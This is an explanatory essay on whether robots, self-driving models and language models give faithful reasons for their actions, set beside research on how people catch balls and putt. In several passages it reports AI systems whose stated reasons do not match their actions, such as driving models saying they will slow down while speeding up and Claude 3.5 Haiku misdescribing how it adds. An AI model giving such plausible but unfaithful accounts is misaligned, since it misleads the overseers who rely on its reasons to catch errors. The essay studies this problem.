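# Whether AI agents can give faithful verbal reasons for fast sensorimotor decisions

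## What a faithful reason is, and how people and robots control movement

Some robots and self-driving cars now produce sentences about their own movements. For example, a car might brake as a cyclist swerves into its lane and log the text "slowing for the cyclist ahead". This sentence gives the cyclist as the reason for braking, which may be true. But the car may have braked because the van in front did, and the software may have mentioned the cyclist because there was one in the picture and people tend to mention cyclists when they describe such pictures. A passenger couldn't tell from the text which had happened.

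The problem arises for every embodied agent, an AI system that senses the physical world and moves a body or vehicle in it. People who supervise these agents would like to rely on the agents' stated reasons to catch a bad decision before it does harm, or to find out afterwards what went wrong. People are a useful comparison because they also move quickly and then explain themselves, and psychologists have long checked those explanations against the movements.

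A verbal report can be a plan given before an action, a commentary given during it, or an explanation given afterwards. An explanation cannot have caused the movement, so the only question is whether it names the right causes. A plan ("I'll slow down, that cyclist may pull out") can help to cause the action, but we also have to ask whether the agent acted on it, because an agent may write a plan and then act on something else. The early words of a commentary might still affect the end of a long movement, but commentary on a fast movement is in practice an explanation that starts early.

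### Faithful, plausible and functional reasons

The terms "plausible" and "faithful" come from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They give the example of a system in which a separate component is trained on sample explanations to write its own. The component learns to write convincing explanations, but its training doesn't guarantee that they reflect how the system made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons given with it. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. If the car's braking depended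 on a strip of shadow along the kerb, most readers would take a true report of this as a sign of a malfunction.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) add a property relevant to machines that write before they act. They call reasoning functional if it improves performance, whether or not it reflects how the agent's policy selects its action. The policy is the learned function that turns what the agent senses into what it does.

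Learning to write reasoning text can improve a model's decisions even when the text plays no part in them, as Lu, You and colleagues (2026) showed in *TacitVLA*. They trained the same model without reasoning text, with text that the action-producing part could read, and with the same text hidden from that part. On LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with altered conditions, the three versions succeeded in 67.6%, 73.5% and 72.9% of cases. In simulated driving they scored 46.4%, 52.3% and 52.5%. Nearly all the benefit came from learning to write the text, which improved the model's internal representation of the scene. When the text is hidden, what the model writes about the current moment cannot affect its current movement. The text might still be accurate, since it draws on the same representation as the movement does, but the higher scores are not evidence that it is.

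A bad decision can also have a faithful explanation. If a car's software incorrectly writes that the cyclist has stopped, and the car drives on for that reason, the software has given a faithful account of the decision. That account would be very useful to an investigator.

There is some reason to expect plausible explanations from these models by default, because the reasoning text they learn from need not come from the person who moved the robot. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini model split videos of demonstrations into stages and write a one-sentence plan for each stage, which the researchers then checked by hand. The person who had steered the robot arm contributed no reasons. A policy trained on such data therefore learns to write roughly what a competent onlooker would say.

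### The overwrite test

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before it acts, presented as its reasoning. A policy that writes one has a simple mathematical form. Let o stand for the observation (camera images, and usually the agent's own state or recent motion), z for the trace and a for the action. Then

p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) · p(a | z, o)

The policy draws a text z given the observation o, and then draws an action a given both. The equation is just the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any joint distribution of text and action, including one in which the text has no effect on the action. The last factor is also conditioned on o, which means the part of the policy that produces the action still receives the camera images directly. Training may well therefore end in a policy for which p(a | z, o) = p(a | o), meaning the movement is the same whatever the text.

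Foutter and colleagues define the opposite extreme. They divide the trace into a scene description, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre, and call a policy mechanistically faithful if each stage depends only on the one before it and the action depends only on the manoeuvre. A causal test is to overwrite "lane keeping" with "turn right" while keeping the camera images the same. The path must then bend to the right, with no separate influence from the images that could return the car to its lane.

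Taken literally, this requirement is too strict, because "turn right" does not give the radius of the bend or the distance to the kerb, and a policy that steered by the words alone would soon hit something. A more reasonable requirement is that the trace determines which manoeuvre the agent performs, while the images supply the measurements. Even then, the words can explain only part of the movement, because the measurements never pass through the text.

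The test of a faithful reason is to keep the scene the same, change the text and see whether the action changes in the way the new text calls for. It is not enough for the action to change in some way. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes edits to the reasoning of a robot-arm policy, such as turning "is now holding" into "is now not holding". The gripper commands then differed from the original run in 18.6% to 26.7% of edited traces, but the robot did not consistently move as the new text called for. Replacing the reasoning with gibberish changed the commands in 22.2% of traces, about as often as the meaningful edits did.

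Comparing separately trained models cannot replace the test either. A model trained without reasoning might drive just as well as one trained with it, but *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) points out that this kind of experiment cannot determine whether a given model's path depends on the content of its reasoning. Determining that requires intervening on the reasoning text.

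A weaker check is reasoning-action agreement, which tests only whether the movement matches the words. Faithfulness requires agreement, so a mismatch shows that the stated reason is unfaithful. When Foutter and colleagues used an image model to add a cyclist to a road scene, one driving model wrote that it should slow down while its planned path sped up, and another wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing. Agreement does not prove faithfulness, however, because the policy can reach a matching action without using the text. Confusingly, Wu and colleagues call this agreement "embodied CoT faithfulness" (CoT is short for chain of thought).

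The overwrite test doesn't work on an explanation given after the action, because changing the explanation can't change what was done. The experimenter has to alter the scene instead. If the car brakes just as hard with the cyclist edited out, then the cyclist was not the reason, or at least not a necessary one. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to eight models that answer questions about images. The researchers removed one object from each image, measured how far the probabilities of the answers shifted, and checked whether the explanation mentioned the object. Explanations written after the answer tracked the influential objects better than reasoning written before it, contrary to the intuition that thinking aloud reveals more. However, these models only answered questions and did not control movement.

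All of these tests are indirect because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, the decision process cannot be observed directly. Each way of measuring faithfulness also relies on its own assumptions.

### From camera image to motor command

Many recent robots run a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and text and outputs movements. It usually has two parts. One is a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text and holds most of the background knowledge. In each round, it receives the latest images, the instruction ("put the bowl on the plate") and, in many designs, the robot's current state, such as the positions of its joints. It turns these inputs into large arrays of numbers rather than sentences, although the same network can also produce sentences.

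The other part, which engineers call the action expert, produces the movement. In the common design that *AdaVLA* (2026) sets out, it starts from a table of random numbers, with one row for each future time step and one column for each quantity it has to control. During training it receives blends of noise and real demonstrated movements:

A(τ) = (1 − τ) ε + τ A

Here ε is the noise, A is the demonstrated movement, and τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement). The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement, given the observation. In use, it takes a few small steps in the predicted direction until the random table has become a usable set of commands. This method is called flow matching. Some other models, such as OpenVLA, generate actions one token at a time, as a language model generates text.

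The output is an action chunk, a short run of motor commands that the robot carries out before it runs the policy again. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) gives typical figures of 5 to 10 refinement steps and 10 to 50 commands per chunk. In a reasoning model, the vision-language part first writes text, one token at a time, and the action expert then receives that text along with its other inputs. The policy of Wu and colleagues itself determines when to write. It emits one marker before it writes and a different one before it acts, so a single written plan can cover many movements.

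Chunks limit how fine-grained a true reason can be. The policy computes all the commands in a chunk together, so the fourth command has no reason separate from the chunk's. Chunks also make the robot act on older images. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) define observation staleness as the average time between capturing an image and executing an action that the policy generated from it. If a robot waits 100 ms for each chunk and then carries out five commands of 50 ms each, their formula gives 200 ms. A commentary based on the newest image could therefore mention a cyclist who appeared after the policy computed the braking.

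### How long things take

The timing of muscles and speech sets similar limits for people. In *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex*, Torell, Rohlén and Dimitriou (2026) analysed experiments in which people held a robotic handle, saw which target they would have to reach, and then felt the handle jerk their hand towards the target or away from it. Muscles respond to such a jerk in stages. A short-latency reflex, which in its simplest form runs through the spinal cord alone, begins after 20 to 25 ms. A long-latency reflex that also involves the brain starts at 50 ms, and researchers treat activity from about 100 ms as voluntary. *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions* puts the fastest voluntary responses at 90 to 100 ms. In these experiments, the position of the target mattered most in the late part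 of the long-latency reflex, from 75 to 99 ms.

So a goal shapes the response before the person has had time to decide anything about the jerk. Earlier work that Torell and colleagues cite found that long-latency reflexes also depend on verbal information. Words can therefore prepare a reflex, though they come far too late to steer it. Engineers would call this an outer loop, which sets goals, around a faster inner loop, which carries them out.

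Corrections guided by sight are slower than reflexes but still quick. In *Intercepting moving targets* (Brenner, Bom and Smeets, 2026), 22 people tried to hit a disc moving across a screen, and the disc jumped 1 cm sideways just after they began moving their finger. They began to correct after 114 ms, whether they slid the finger through the disc or lifted it to tap. The figure depends on the task and the method of measurement, and published values vary widely. For instance, *Investigating the Speed and Accuracy of Human Movement Corrections* (Abdulrabba, Facchini and Manson, 2025) found that people corrected sooner when the target was a finger of their other hand than when it was a light.

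Speaking takes longer than making a fast movement. Torreira, Bögels and Levinson (2015), in *Breathing for answering*, cite 600 to 1,200 ms to begin naming a picture and 1,500 ms to begin a simple sentence about one. In Brenner's experiment, the entire attempt took a little over 500 ms, from the appearance of the disc to the hit or miss. Saying the words then takes more time. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* gives an average of seven syllables a second, and at that rate "I braked because a cyclist pulled out" takes about 1.3 seconds to say.

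Machines generate text faster than people talk, but generating it still slows them down. The table includes measurements from Lu and colleagues, *In-Context VLA* (2026), and *DualCoT-VLA* (2026). The reasoning in *In-Context VLA* was about 256 tokens long. The models and hardware differ between rows, so the fair comparison is within a row.

| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Short-latency stretch reflex begins | 20–25 ms | Torell and colleagues |
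| Long-latency stretch reflex begins | 50 ms | Torell and colleagues |
| Voluntary response to a push begins | about 100 ms | Torell and colleagues |
| Finger starts to correct for a target jump | 114 ms | Brenner and colleagues |
| Speaker begins to name a picture | 600–1,200 ms | Torreira and colleagues |
| Speaker begins a simple sentence | 1,500 ms | Torreira and colleagues |
| Robot arm carries out one command (at 20 a second) | 50 ms | Lu and colleagues |
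| Robot model π0 starts a new chunk | every 500 ms | *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* |
| Driving model computes a path, without and with text first | 127 and 269 ms | Lu and colleagues |
| Robot-arm model computes a chunk, without and with text first | 147 and 495 ms | Lu and colleagues |
| Robot model computes an action, without and with text first | 73 and 359 ms | *In-Context VLA* |
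| Robot model computes a chunk, without and with text first | 76 and 3,179 ms | *DualCoT-VLA* |

A car at 50 km/h travels about two metres in the extra 142 ms that the driving model needs for text. Delays of this size matter for robot arms too. Wen and colleagues tested simulated arms on objects moving at 0.1 metres per second, which travel one centimetre in 100 ms. A 100 ms computing delay cut the success rate on one task from 71.5% to 40.5%, but on another only from 86.5% to 74.0%.

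Designers can avoid the wait by letting the model write while the robot moves. On a set of counting tasks, Lu and colleagues had their model compute a chunk first and then write its next note while the arm carried out the chunk. Writing took 93 ms and the movement took 800 ms, so the note added no delay. The note helped with later chunks by recording what the robot had already done, but it could not have caused the current chunk, which the model had already computed. Text can cause the current action only if the model writes it first, which delays the movement.

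The figures in the table show that spoken words do not control a correction that starts after 114 ms. People's accounts of fast movements may still be true, because a person could notice the jump, correct for it and afterwards remember both accurately.

### What skilled people can and cannot state

Whether they remember accurately depends partly on the kind of knowledge the movement used. Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, which a person can state, from procedural knowledge, which a person shows by doing something and may be unable to state. Knowing the speed limit is declarative, while knowing how to keep a bicycle upright is mostly procedural.

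In the classic accounts of skill learning, people guide themselves with words at first and stop needing them with practice. Paul Fitts and Michael Posner's 1967 book *Human Performance* described three stages. In the cognitive stage, learners work out what to do and often talk themselves through it. In the associative stage, they make fewer errors and join the parts of the movement together. In the autonomous stage, they perform the skill with little attention. John Anderson's 1982 paper *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* proposed that beginners hold facts about the task in memory and interpret them step by step. Practice then compiles the facts into specific if-then rules, which produce the right step without the person having to recall the facts. For example, a learner driver recites "mirror, signal, manoeuvre", but years later can change lanes while holding a conversation.

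On this account, an expert may still remember the old facts and can recite the textbook rule when asked how they make a movement. That rule was once a faithful description and still sounds plausible, but as stated it may no longer produce the movement.

People may learn some skills without ever putting them into words. Kleynen, Braun and colleagues (2014), in *Using a Delphi Technique to Seek Consensus Regarding Definitions, Descriptions and Classification*, surveyed 49 researchers, therapists, coaches and teachers about explicit and implicit motor learning. In the second round, 95.5% accepted a definition of explicit learning as learning that generates verbal knowledge of the movement, involves cognitive stages and depends on working memory. For implicit learning, 88.6% accepted a definition in which the learner gains little or no verbal knowledge and learns without awareness.

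People often confuse the claim that they cannot report how a skill works with the claim that reporting it harms the skill. The harm supposedly comes from explicit monitoring, which means attending step by step to a movement that normally runs without attention. Either claim could be true without the other. A typist might be unable to say where the keys are and type no worse for having tried, and a golfer might describe a putting stroke correctly and then miss.

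The survey suggests that specialists keep the claims apart. In its first round, 81.6% of the panel wanted the definition of implicit learning to include little or no gain in verbal knowledge, but only 42.9% wanted it to include robustness to disruption, well short of the 70% needed for consensus. The evidence is weak because disruption covers more than being asked to talk, and because the panel voted on a definition rather than testing either claim. The two claims also need different experiments. To test the first, researchers compare what people say with measurements of what they did. To test the second, they ask only some people to describe the skill, then compare how well both groups perform. Only the first claim bears directly on whether a stated reason is true, since the second is about the drawback of asking for one, which for a robot is mostly delay.

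## Catching a ball: what catchers do and what they say they do

To check what people say about a movement, researchers need to know how people control it, and for most skills they still disagree about that. But they largely agree on how people catch a ball thrown straight at them. Catchers run forwards or back so that their gaze keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

### Why a rising gaze leads to the ball

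The angle of gaze, α, is the angle above the horizontal of the line from the eye to the ball. Suppose the ball starts at the height of the catcher's eyes, with upward speed u and horizontal speed v, and ignore air resistance. The ball returns to eye height at time T = 2u/g, where g is 9.8 m/s². Its height above the eyes at time t is ut − gt²/2, which is the same as gt(T − t)/2. If the catcher is standing in the right place, the ball still has a horizontal distance of v(T − t) to travel. The tangent of α is the height divided by the distance, so T − t cancels:

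tan α = gt / (2v)

The tangent therefore grows steadily until the ball arrives. The angle also grows, but more and more slowly, because equal steps in the tangent add fewer degrees as the line gets steeper.

If the catcher stands m metres too far back, the remaining distance is v(T − t) + m, and the formula becomes

tan α = gt / (2v) × v(T − t) / (v(T − t) + m)

The second fraction shrinks to zero as the ball comes down, so the gaze rises and then falls. If the catcher stands too close, m is negative and the fraction grows without limit, so the gaze rises faster and faster until the ball passes overhead.

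For example, a ball with v = 10 m/s and u = 10 m/s comes down 20.4 metres away after 2.04 seconds. The table gives the gaze angle for catchers standing in three places.

| Time since the throw | In the right place | 5 m too far back | 5 m too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 13.8° | 10.5° | 19.9° |
| 1.0 s | 26.1° | 18.3° | 43.3° |
| 1.5 s | 36.3° | 20.9° | 84.1° |
| 2.0 s | 44.4° | 4.2° | ball has passed |

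The same angle can guide someone who is running. If the runner keeps tan α equal to ct, for some constant c, then the distance to the ball is its height divided by ct, or g(T − t)/(2c). This reaches zero when the ball returns to eye height, so the runner and the ball arrive together without the runner having to work out where the ball will land.

In *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) describe how catchers adjust their running speed. A catcher running forwards speeds up if their gaze starts to drop and slows down if its rise starts to accelerate, and a catcher running backwards does the reverse. They credit the idea to Chapman (1968), who proved that the angle of gaze rises throughout for a ball without air resistance. Later researchers extended the proof to balls slowed by the air and filmed people running to catch. The theory accounts for 99% of the variance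 in those data. It covers only balls coming straight at the catcher, and researchers still disagree about how people combine these speed changes with running sideways.

### What catchers say

In the first experiment by Reed and colleagues, 18 people aged 19 to 27, who all considered themselves above average at ball games, imagined a ball thrown from 20 metres away. They were asked how they would know whether to stay where they were, run forwards or run back. Only one, a physics graduate student trying to work out the answer from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and his theory of how catchers use it was wrong. Some of the others said they relied on experience, which is no doubt true but doesn't explain what they had learned. The rest said they would stay put if the ball peaked halfway between the thrower and themselves, run forwards if it peaked nearer the thrower, and run back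 if it peaked nearer them.

This is reasonable physics, since a ball peaks halfway if there is no air resistance, but catchers can't be using it. They start running in the right direction before the ball peaks, and they can't see when it peaks. In the example above, the ball peaks at 1.02 seconds, when a well-placed catcher's gaze is passing 26.6° and still rising smoothly. Reed and colleagues suspect that people imagine the flight from the side, where the peak is easy to see.

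People might not think to mention something they know when asked an open question, so in the second experiment the researchers explained the angle of gaze to 24 students, using a rocket and a parachutist as examples. The students then described how the angle would change as they watched a ball thrown gently from 8 metres away. They did this for a ball that landed short, one caught at knee height, one caught in front of the eyes, one caught high above the head and one that flew over. Three judges scored each description as right, partly right or wrong.

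Average accuracy was 28% for the ball caught in front of the eyes and as high as 98% for the others. Most students thought the gaze would go up and then down, and they were just as confident about this as about their correct answers. Skilled players were no more accurate than people who rarely played. Even the correct answers may have come from the false theory that the gaze goes up and down with the ball, which gives the right answer for a ball that lands short but the wrong one for a ball that arrives at eye level.

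The third experiment used real balls, because imagining a catch is different from making one. Nine students chose from seven descriptions of how their gaze changed, first while imagining a catch and then after each of 20 throws. The researchers filmed the students and told them to concentrate on their gaze during the throws. For balls caught in front of the face, mean accuracy was 0.44 before catching and 0.53 afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. On film, each student's gaze rose at a decreasing rate during their catch closest to eye level, but only one student chose that description. Six chose "up then constant", and two chose a sudden drop at the last moment.

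I would put less weight on this third result.

Nine people is a small sample, and "up then constant" is an understandable description of a rise that slows. A last-moment drop can also be real if the ball arrives just below the eyes, although Reed and colleagues argue that a reflex blink would hide it.

The second experiment is stronger evidence. People know whether they are looking up or down, and the students described the gaze correctly for the other flights, so they can put the signal into words. But here they confidently described a gaze that rises and then falls, which happens when the ball is going to land in front of the catcher. Anyone who ran so as to produce that pattern would miss the ball. Skilled typists also give false reports of their own movements.

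One objection is that catchers may control some other quantity that varies with the angle of gaze, and that they might be able to report that quantity. Reed and colleagues reply that anyone who consciously knew such a quantity could easily use it to work out how their gaze moves. This is plausible, but it assumes that people are good at drawing that inference while answering an experimenter's questions.

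The best players may also describe themselves more accurately. Bermúdez's *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?* discusses the cricket rule "keep your eye on the ball". An early study found that batters look away from the ball to where they expect it to bounce, which suggested that the rule was false. A later study found that elite batters keep their heads pointed at the ball throughout its flight, and move their eyes ahead to the point of contact in time to see the ball hit the bat. The rule was therefore roughly true of elite batters, though less so of good club players.

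### Whether catchers know the rule

Some psychologists would deny that the catching experiments reveal unconscious knowledge. Shanks and St. John argued in 1994 that people who speak grammatically without being able to state the rules may hold those rules in the connection strengths of a neural network. Nobody can report a connection strength, so in their view failing to report one falls outside the debate about unconscious knowledge.

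The brain may well store the catching rule in this way. Reed and colleagues describe an artificial network that took in the changing angle of gaze and produced acceleration forwards or backwards. Its designers kept the variants that got closest to the ball and recombined them. After about 50 rounds, the network ran so that its angle of gaze rose at a decreasing rate, although nobody had given it that rule. Reed and colleagues accept that people's knowledge probably takes this form too, but they note that their second and third experiments asked about the angle of gaze, which is the network's input and which people can report. The objection may still hold for the rule that links the angle to the running. But that dispute is about what counts as knowledge, and the catchers' explanations are false either way.

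Philosophers have a related dispute about whether skill consists of knowing facts. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that it does not. If acting intelligently always required considering a fact first, then considering that fact intelligently would require considering another, and nobody could ever begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a common reply: people can use a fact without deliberately considering it, as when a driver who knows that the light is red simply brakes. Ryle also argued that knowing the facts isn't enough. In the encyclopedia's example, an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil "that is a way in which you could swim too", but the pupil, having learned this fact, may still be unable to swim. Likewise, someone who has just read the gaze rule won't necessarily catch any better.

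Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, defend the opposing view. They divide skill into knowledge of facts, such as what to do to start an action, and motor acuity, the precision that comes with practice and may not require such knowledge. They also deny that people must be able to put their knowledge into words. Their example is a punch-drunk boxer who can't describe how he fights a left-hander but can swing his fists and say "this is how". Both sides can therefore accept that a skilled catcher may be unable to explain catching, and neither gives a reason to trust any explanation the catcher does offer.

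The strategy can be described briefly and accurately, so language is not what stops catchers from explaining it. Researchers found it by working out the geometry and measuring how people run. A catcher who reads their work can describe the strategy correctly, but that description comes from reading and would stay the same if the catcher began to run differently.

### A language model's account of its own addition

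Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mismatch in their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku by examining its internal computation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimated the size of the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

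Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add in its head without such guidance. The catchers' theory about the top of the flight may also have been learned separately from the skill, if it comes from imagining a side view rather than from catching. One difference is that the schoolbook method gives the right answer, so checking the model's sums could never reveal that its explanation was false.

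Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. But Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* also reports an unfamiliar method of addition, in which Meta's Llama 3.1 8B manipulates circular representations of numbers. A model could not infer from general knowledge of arithmetic that it adds this way.

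### Training models to describe their own computation

If models explain themselves badly because they learned from human explanations, training them on correct explanations of their own behaviour might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using multiple-choice questions that included a hint such as "Hint: A". The model, Qwen3-8B, had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. They obtained the correct explanations by removing the hint and running the model again. Training raised the share of completely right predictions from 8.9% to 83.4%. A different model trained to predict Qwen's answers reached only 58.1%, which suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining itself.

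Li and colleagues nevertheless warn that people may rely too heavily on such explanations, and say high-stakes uses need more rigorous checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that models can be very confident about computations they haven't learned to analyse, and that their reports can change with the wording of the question.

A trained explanation could also go out of date if the model's behaviour changes. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models on explanations of their earlier behaviour, and the models came to explain their current behaviour better. On the hint task, when the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time. This happened only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. When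 the researchers altered the model's internal activations, changes that shifted its answers also tended to shift its explanations (r = 0.89), so the two seem to share much of their computation.

Accurate reports can even appear without training on reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences. One character might care more about the noise of a washing machine than its price. The model never saw these preferences in words. Early in training, its choices already matched the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated preferences matched its choices only weakly (0.25). Later in training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

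During that time, the information about preferences had moved to earlier layers of the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model's existing machinery for producing words could use this information only if it was stored early enough. In a smaller model, training only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers made the reports markedly more faithful. A model can therefore learn to decide well while the relevant information is still stored where its reports can't use it, and the catcher's situation may be similar.

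A report can also be accurate for the wrong reason, as when a catcher describes their strategy correctly because they have read the research. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report internal values such as the activity of a single neuron. With ordinary training, the reports were accurate on normal text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value, the reports often didn't reflect the new one, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to infer the value from other information that usually went with it.

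Tang and colleagues then included replaced values in the training, so that a model could succeed only by reading the value itself. This fixed most of the problem and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. However, the ability did not carry over to neurons or layers left out of the training.

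## Golf putting: whether describing a skill damages it

The catchers described their movement wrongly, but the experimenters did not check whether describing it made them catch worse. Many golfers believe that talking about a stroke ruins it. If they are right, asking skilled performers for their reasons harms their performance, even when the reasons they give are true. Putting is convenient for testing this because the ball lies still, the player chooses when to start, and researchers can measure the result with a ruler.

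### Describing a putt between attempts

Flegal and Anderson (2008), in *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, recruited 80 golfers and divided them into higher-skill and lower-skill groups by their usual score over nine holes. Each golfer practised a 183 cm putt until they made three in a row. Half of each group then spent five minutes writing down every detail they could remember of how they had putted. The other half spent the five minutes rating how pleasant or unpleasant they found words unrelated to golf. Everyone then putted again until they made another three in a row.

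Higher-skill golfers who had described their putting needed twice as many putts as those who had rated words, and did no better than the lower-skill golfers. For lower-skill golfers, describing the putt made no measurable difference, though it may have helped slightly.

The higher-skill golfers were decent amateurs, averaging 42.5 strokes over nine holes, where par is usually about 36. Anderson suggested in the University of St Andrews' press release about the experiment, *Putting off the perfect putt?* (2009), that professionals might be less vulnerable because they have had so much practice at talking about their skill.

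Needing twice as many putts also sounds worse than it is. Suppose a golfer makes each putt with probability p, whatever happened on the one before. The average number of putts needed to make three in a row is then

1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³

This comes to 9.1 putts for a golfer who makes 60% of them and 18.1 for one who makes 45%, so that drop in accuracy is enough to double the count. The count also depends heavily on luck. For the 60% golfer, its standard deviation is about 7 putts, nearly as large as the average. Each of the four groups had only 20 golfers, so a few unlucky ones could have made the effect look much larger than it was.

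### Attention to the stroke, and pressure

Earlier experiments looked at what golfers attend to during the putt itself. Beilock, Carr and colleagues, in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), had 21 experienced golfers putt at a target 1.2 to 1.5 metres away. For one set of 20 putts, the golfers had to say "stop" at the exact moment the club finished its follow-through. For another, they listened to a series of tones and said "tone" when they heard a particular one. The ball stopped an average of 19.4 cm from the target when they attended to the club and 13.7 cm when they listened for tones. The average during practice had been 15.1 cm, so only attending to the club made their putting worse.

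The same researchers also had soccer players dribble a ball through a slalom course. Experts using their right foot did better when distracted, but with their weaker left foot they did better when they focused on it. Novices did better when they focused on whichever foot they were using. Attention can therefore help or harm the same person, depending on how well they have learned the movement. Typists also get worse when they have to focus on their hands.

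One weakness of the golf experiment is that the researchers chose what the golfers had to attend to. They chose the end of the follow-through, which a golfer has no reason to think about because the ball has already left the club. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson contrast this with an experiment by John Toner and Aidan Moran, in which expert golfers consciously corrected a fault of their own choosing and putted as well as before.

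Beilock and Carr argued in 2001 that pressure harms skilled people's performance by making them watch themselves. In one of their experiments, some learners practised putting in front of a video camera, which got them used to feeling self-conscious. Yu (2015) notes in *Choking under pressure* that this training reduced choking, which means performing worse than usual when a lot is at stake.

In other experiments, Beilock and Carr asked novices and experts to write a description of their last putt. The experts mentioned about two fewer steps of the stroke's mechanics than the novices, perhaps because they no longer attended to those steps. Arsal and colleagues object that the instructions asked for a description that would let a friend copy the putt. People may answer such a request from their general knowledge of golf, so the descriptions are poor evidence of what they were thinking as they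 putted.

If watching oneself does harm by bringing back rules learned as a beginner, people who never learned rules should be safe. Rich Masters tested this idea in 1992 with 40 novices, who made 400 practice putts over four days. One group read instructions on how to putt. Another had to call out random letters while putting, which left them little attention for working out rules. On the fifth day, Masters put both groups under stress by offering money and telling them that a golf professional was judging them. Stress harmed the putting of those who had read instructions, but not of those who had called out letters.

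However, the second group had stopped calling out letters by then, so their task became easier just as the stress began. In *Knowledge and conscious control of motor actions under stress*, Mullen, Hardy and Jones (1996) repeated the experiment with 32 people and added a group that kept up the speaking task under stress. Both groups that had learned without instructions went on improving, while the instructed group did not. Oldham (2001) describes another replication that favoured the easier-task explanation, and suggests that the two replications disagreed because they gave people different amounts of practice. Oldham's first attempt to test this failed because the stress had too little effect, but a further experiment supported it. The original experiment and the replication by Mullen and colleagues had only eight people per group, so conflicting results are not very surprising.

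### Three explanations

According to the explicit monitoring account, practice joins the steps of a movement into a single unit that runs without attention. Attending to the steps breaks up the unit, so the person has to start each step separately. This is slower and adds a chance of error at each transition between steps.

A second account is that worry takes up working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, and leaves less of it for the task. This explains failures at mental arithmetic well, and Yu reports that people with the most working memory are the most susceptible, because they normally rely on it most. It explains putting less well, since a practised stroke needs little working memory. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) observe that support for explicit monitoring comes mainly from studies of practised skills such as putting, so the two accounts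 may apply to different tasks.

The third account, which Flegal and Anderson set out to test, is verbal overshadowing. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found that people who had described a bank robber's face from memory were worse at recognising it later. When 22 laboratories repeated a version of this experiment for a 2014 report, describing the face shortly before the line-up lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points. The effect seems to depend on people perceiving more than they can put into words. Describing a wine, for instance, made moderately experienced drinkers worse at recognising it but had no such effect on novices or experts. A practised putt might be similar, because the golfer's memory of it contains far more than they can say.

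The table sets out what each account predicts for an experienced golfer.

| What the golfer does | Explicit monitoring | Working memory | Verbal overshadowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens for tones while putting | No harm | Little harm | No harm |
| Attends to the stroke while putting | Harm | Little harm | No clear prediction |
| Describes the putt, then putts in silence | Harm if attention stays on the described steps | No harm | Harm |
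| Describes a stranger's face, then putts | No harm | No harm | Harm only if describing anything changes how the brain handles the next task |

*Local Navon letter processing affects skilled behaviour* (Lewis and Dawkins, 2015) tested the last two rows. In the first experiment, 20 regular golfers putted after each of several five-minute tasks, and describing the putt did not significantly harm their putting. But some of them had stopped writing after a minute. In the second experiment, 16 regular golfers and 16 novices had to speak for the full five minutes, and the experimenter asked for more about the stance or the grip if they stopped talking. The regular golfers putted less accurately after describing either the putt or a stranger's face than after reading a newspaper. The novices' putting didn't change noticeably in either case.

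In the researchers' statistical analysis, the regular golfers' results were about five times as likely if describing a putt harms putting as if it does not. For describing a face, the ratio was about seven. The face result is hard to explain by explicit monitoring, because a face has nothing to do with the stroke. Lewis and Dawkins think that any analytic task puts people into a deliberate way of working that carries over into the putt. If so, the harm comes from the kind of thinking that careful description requires, whether or not the description is about putting. However, this conclusion rests on 16 golfers making five putts after each task.

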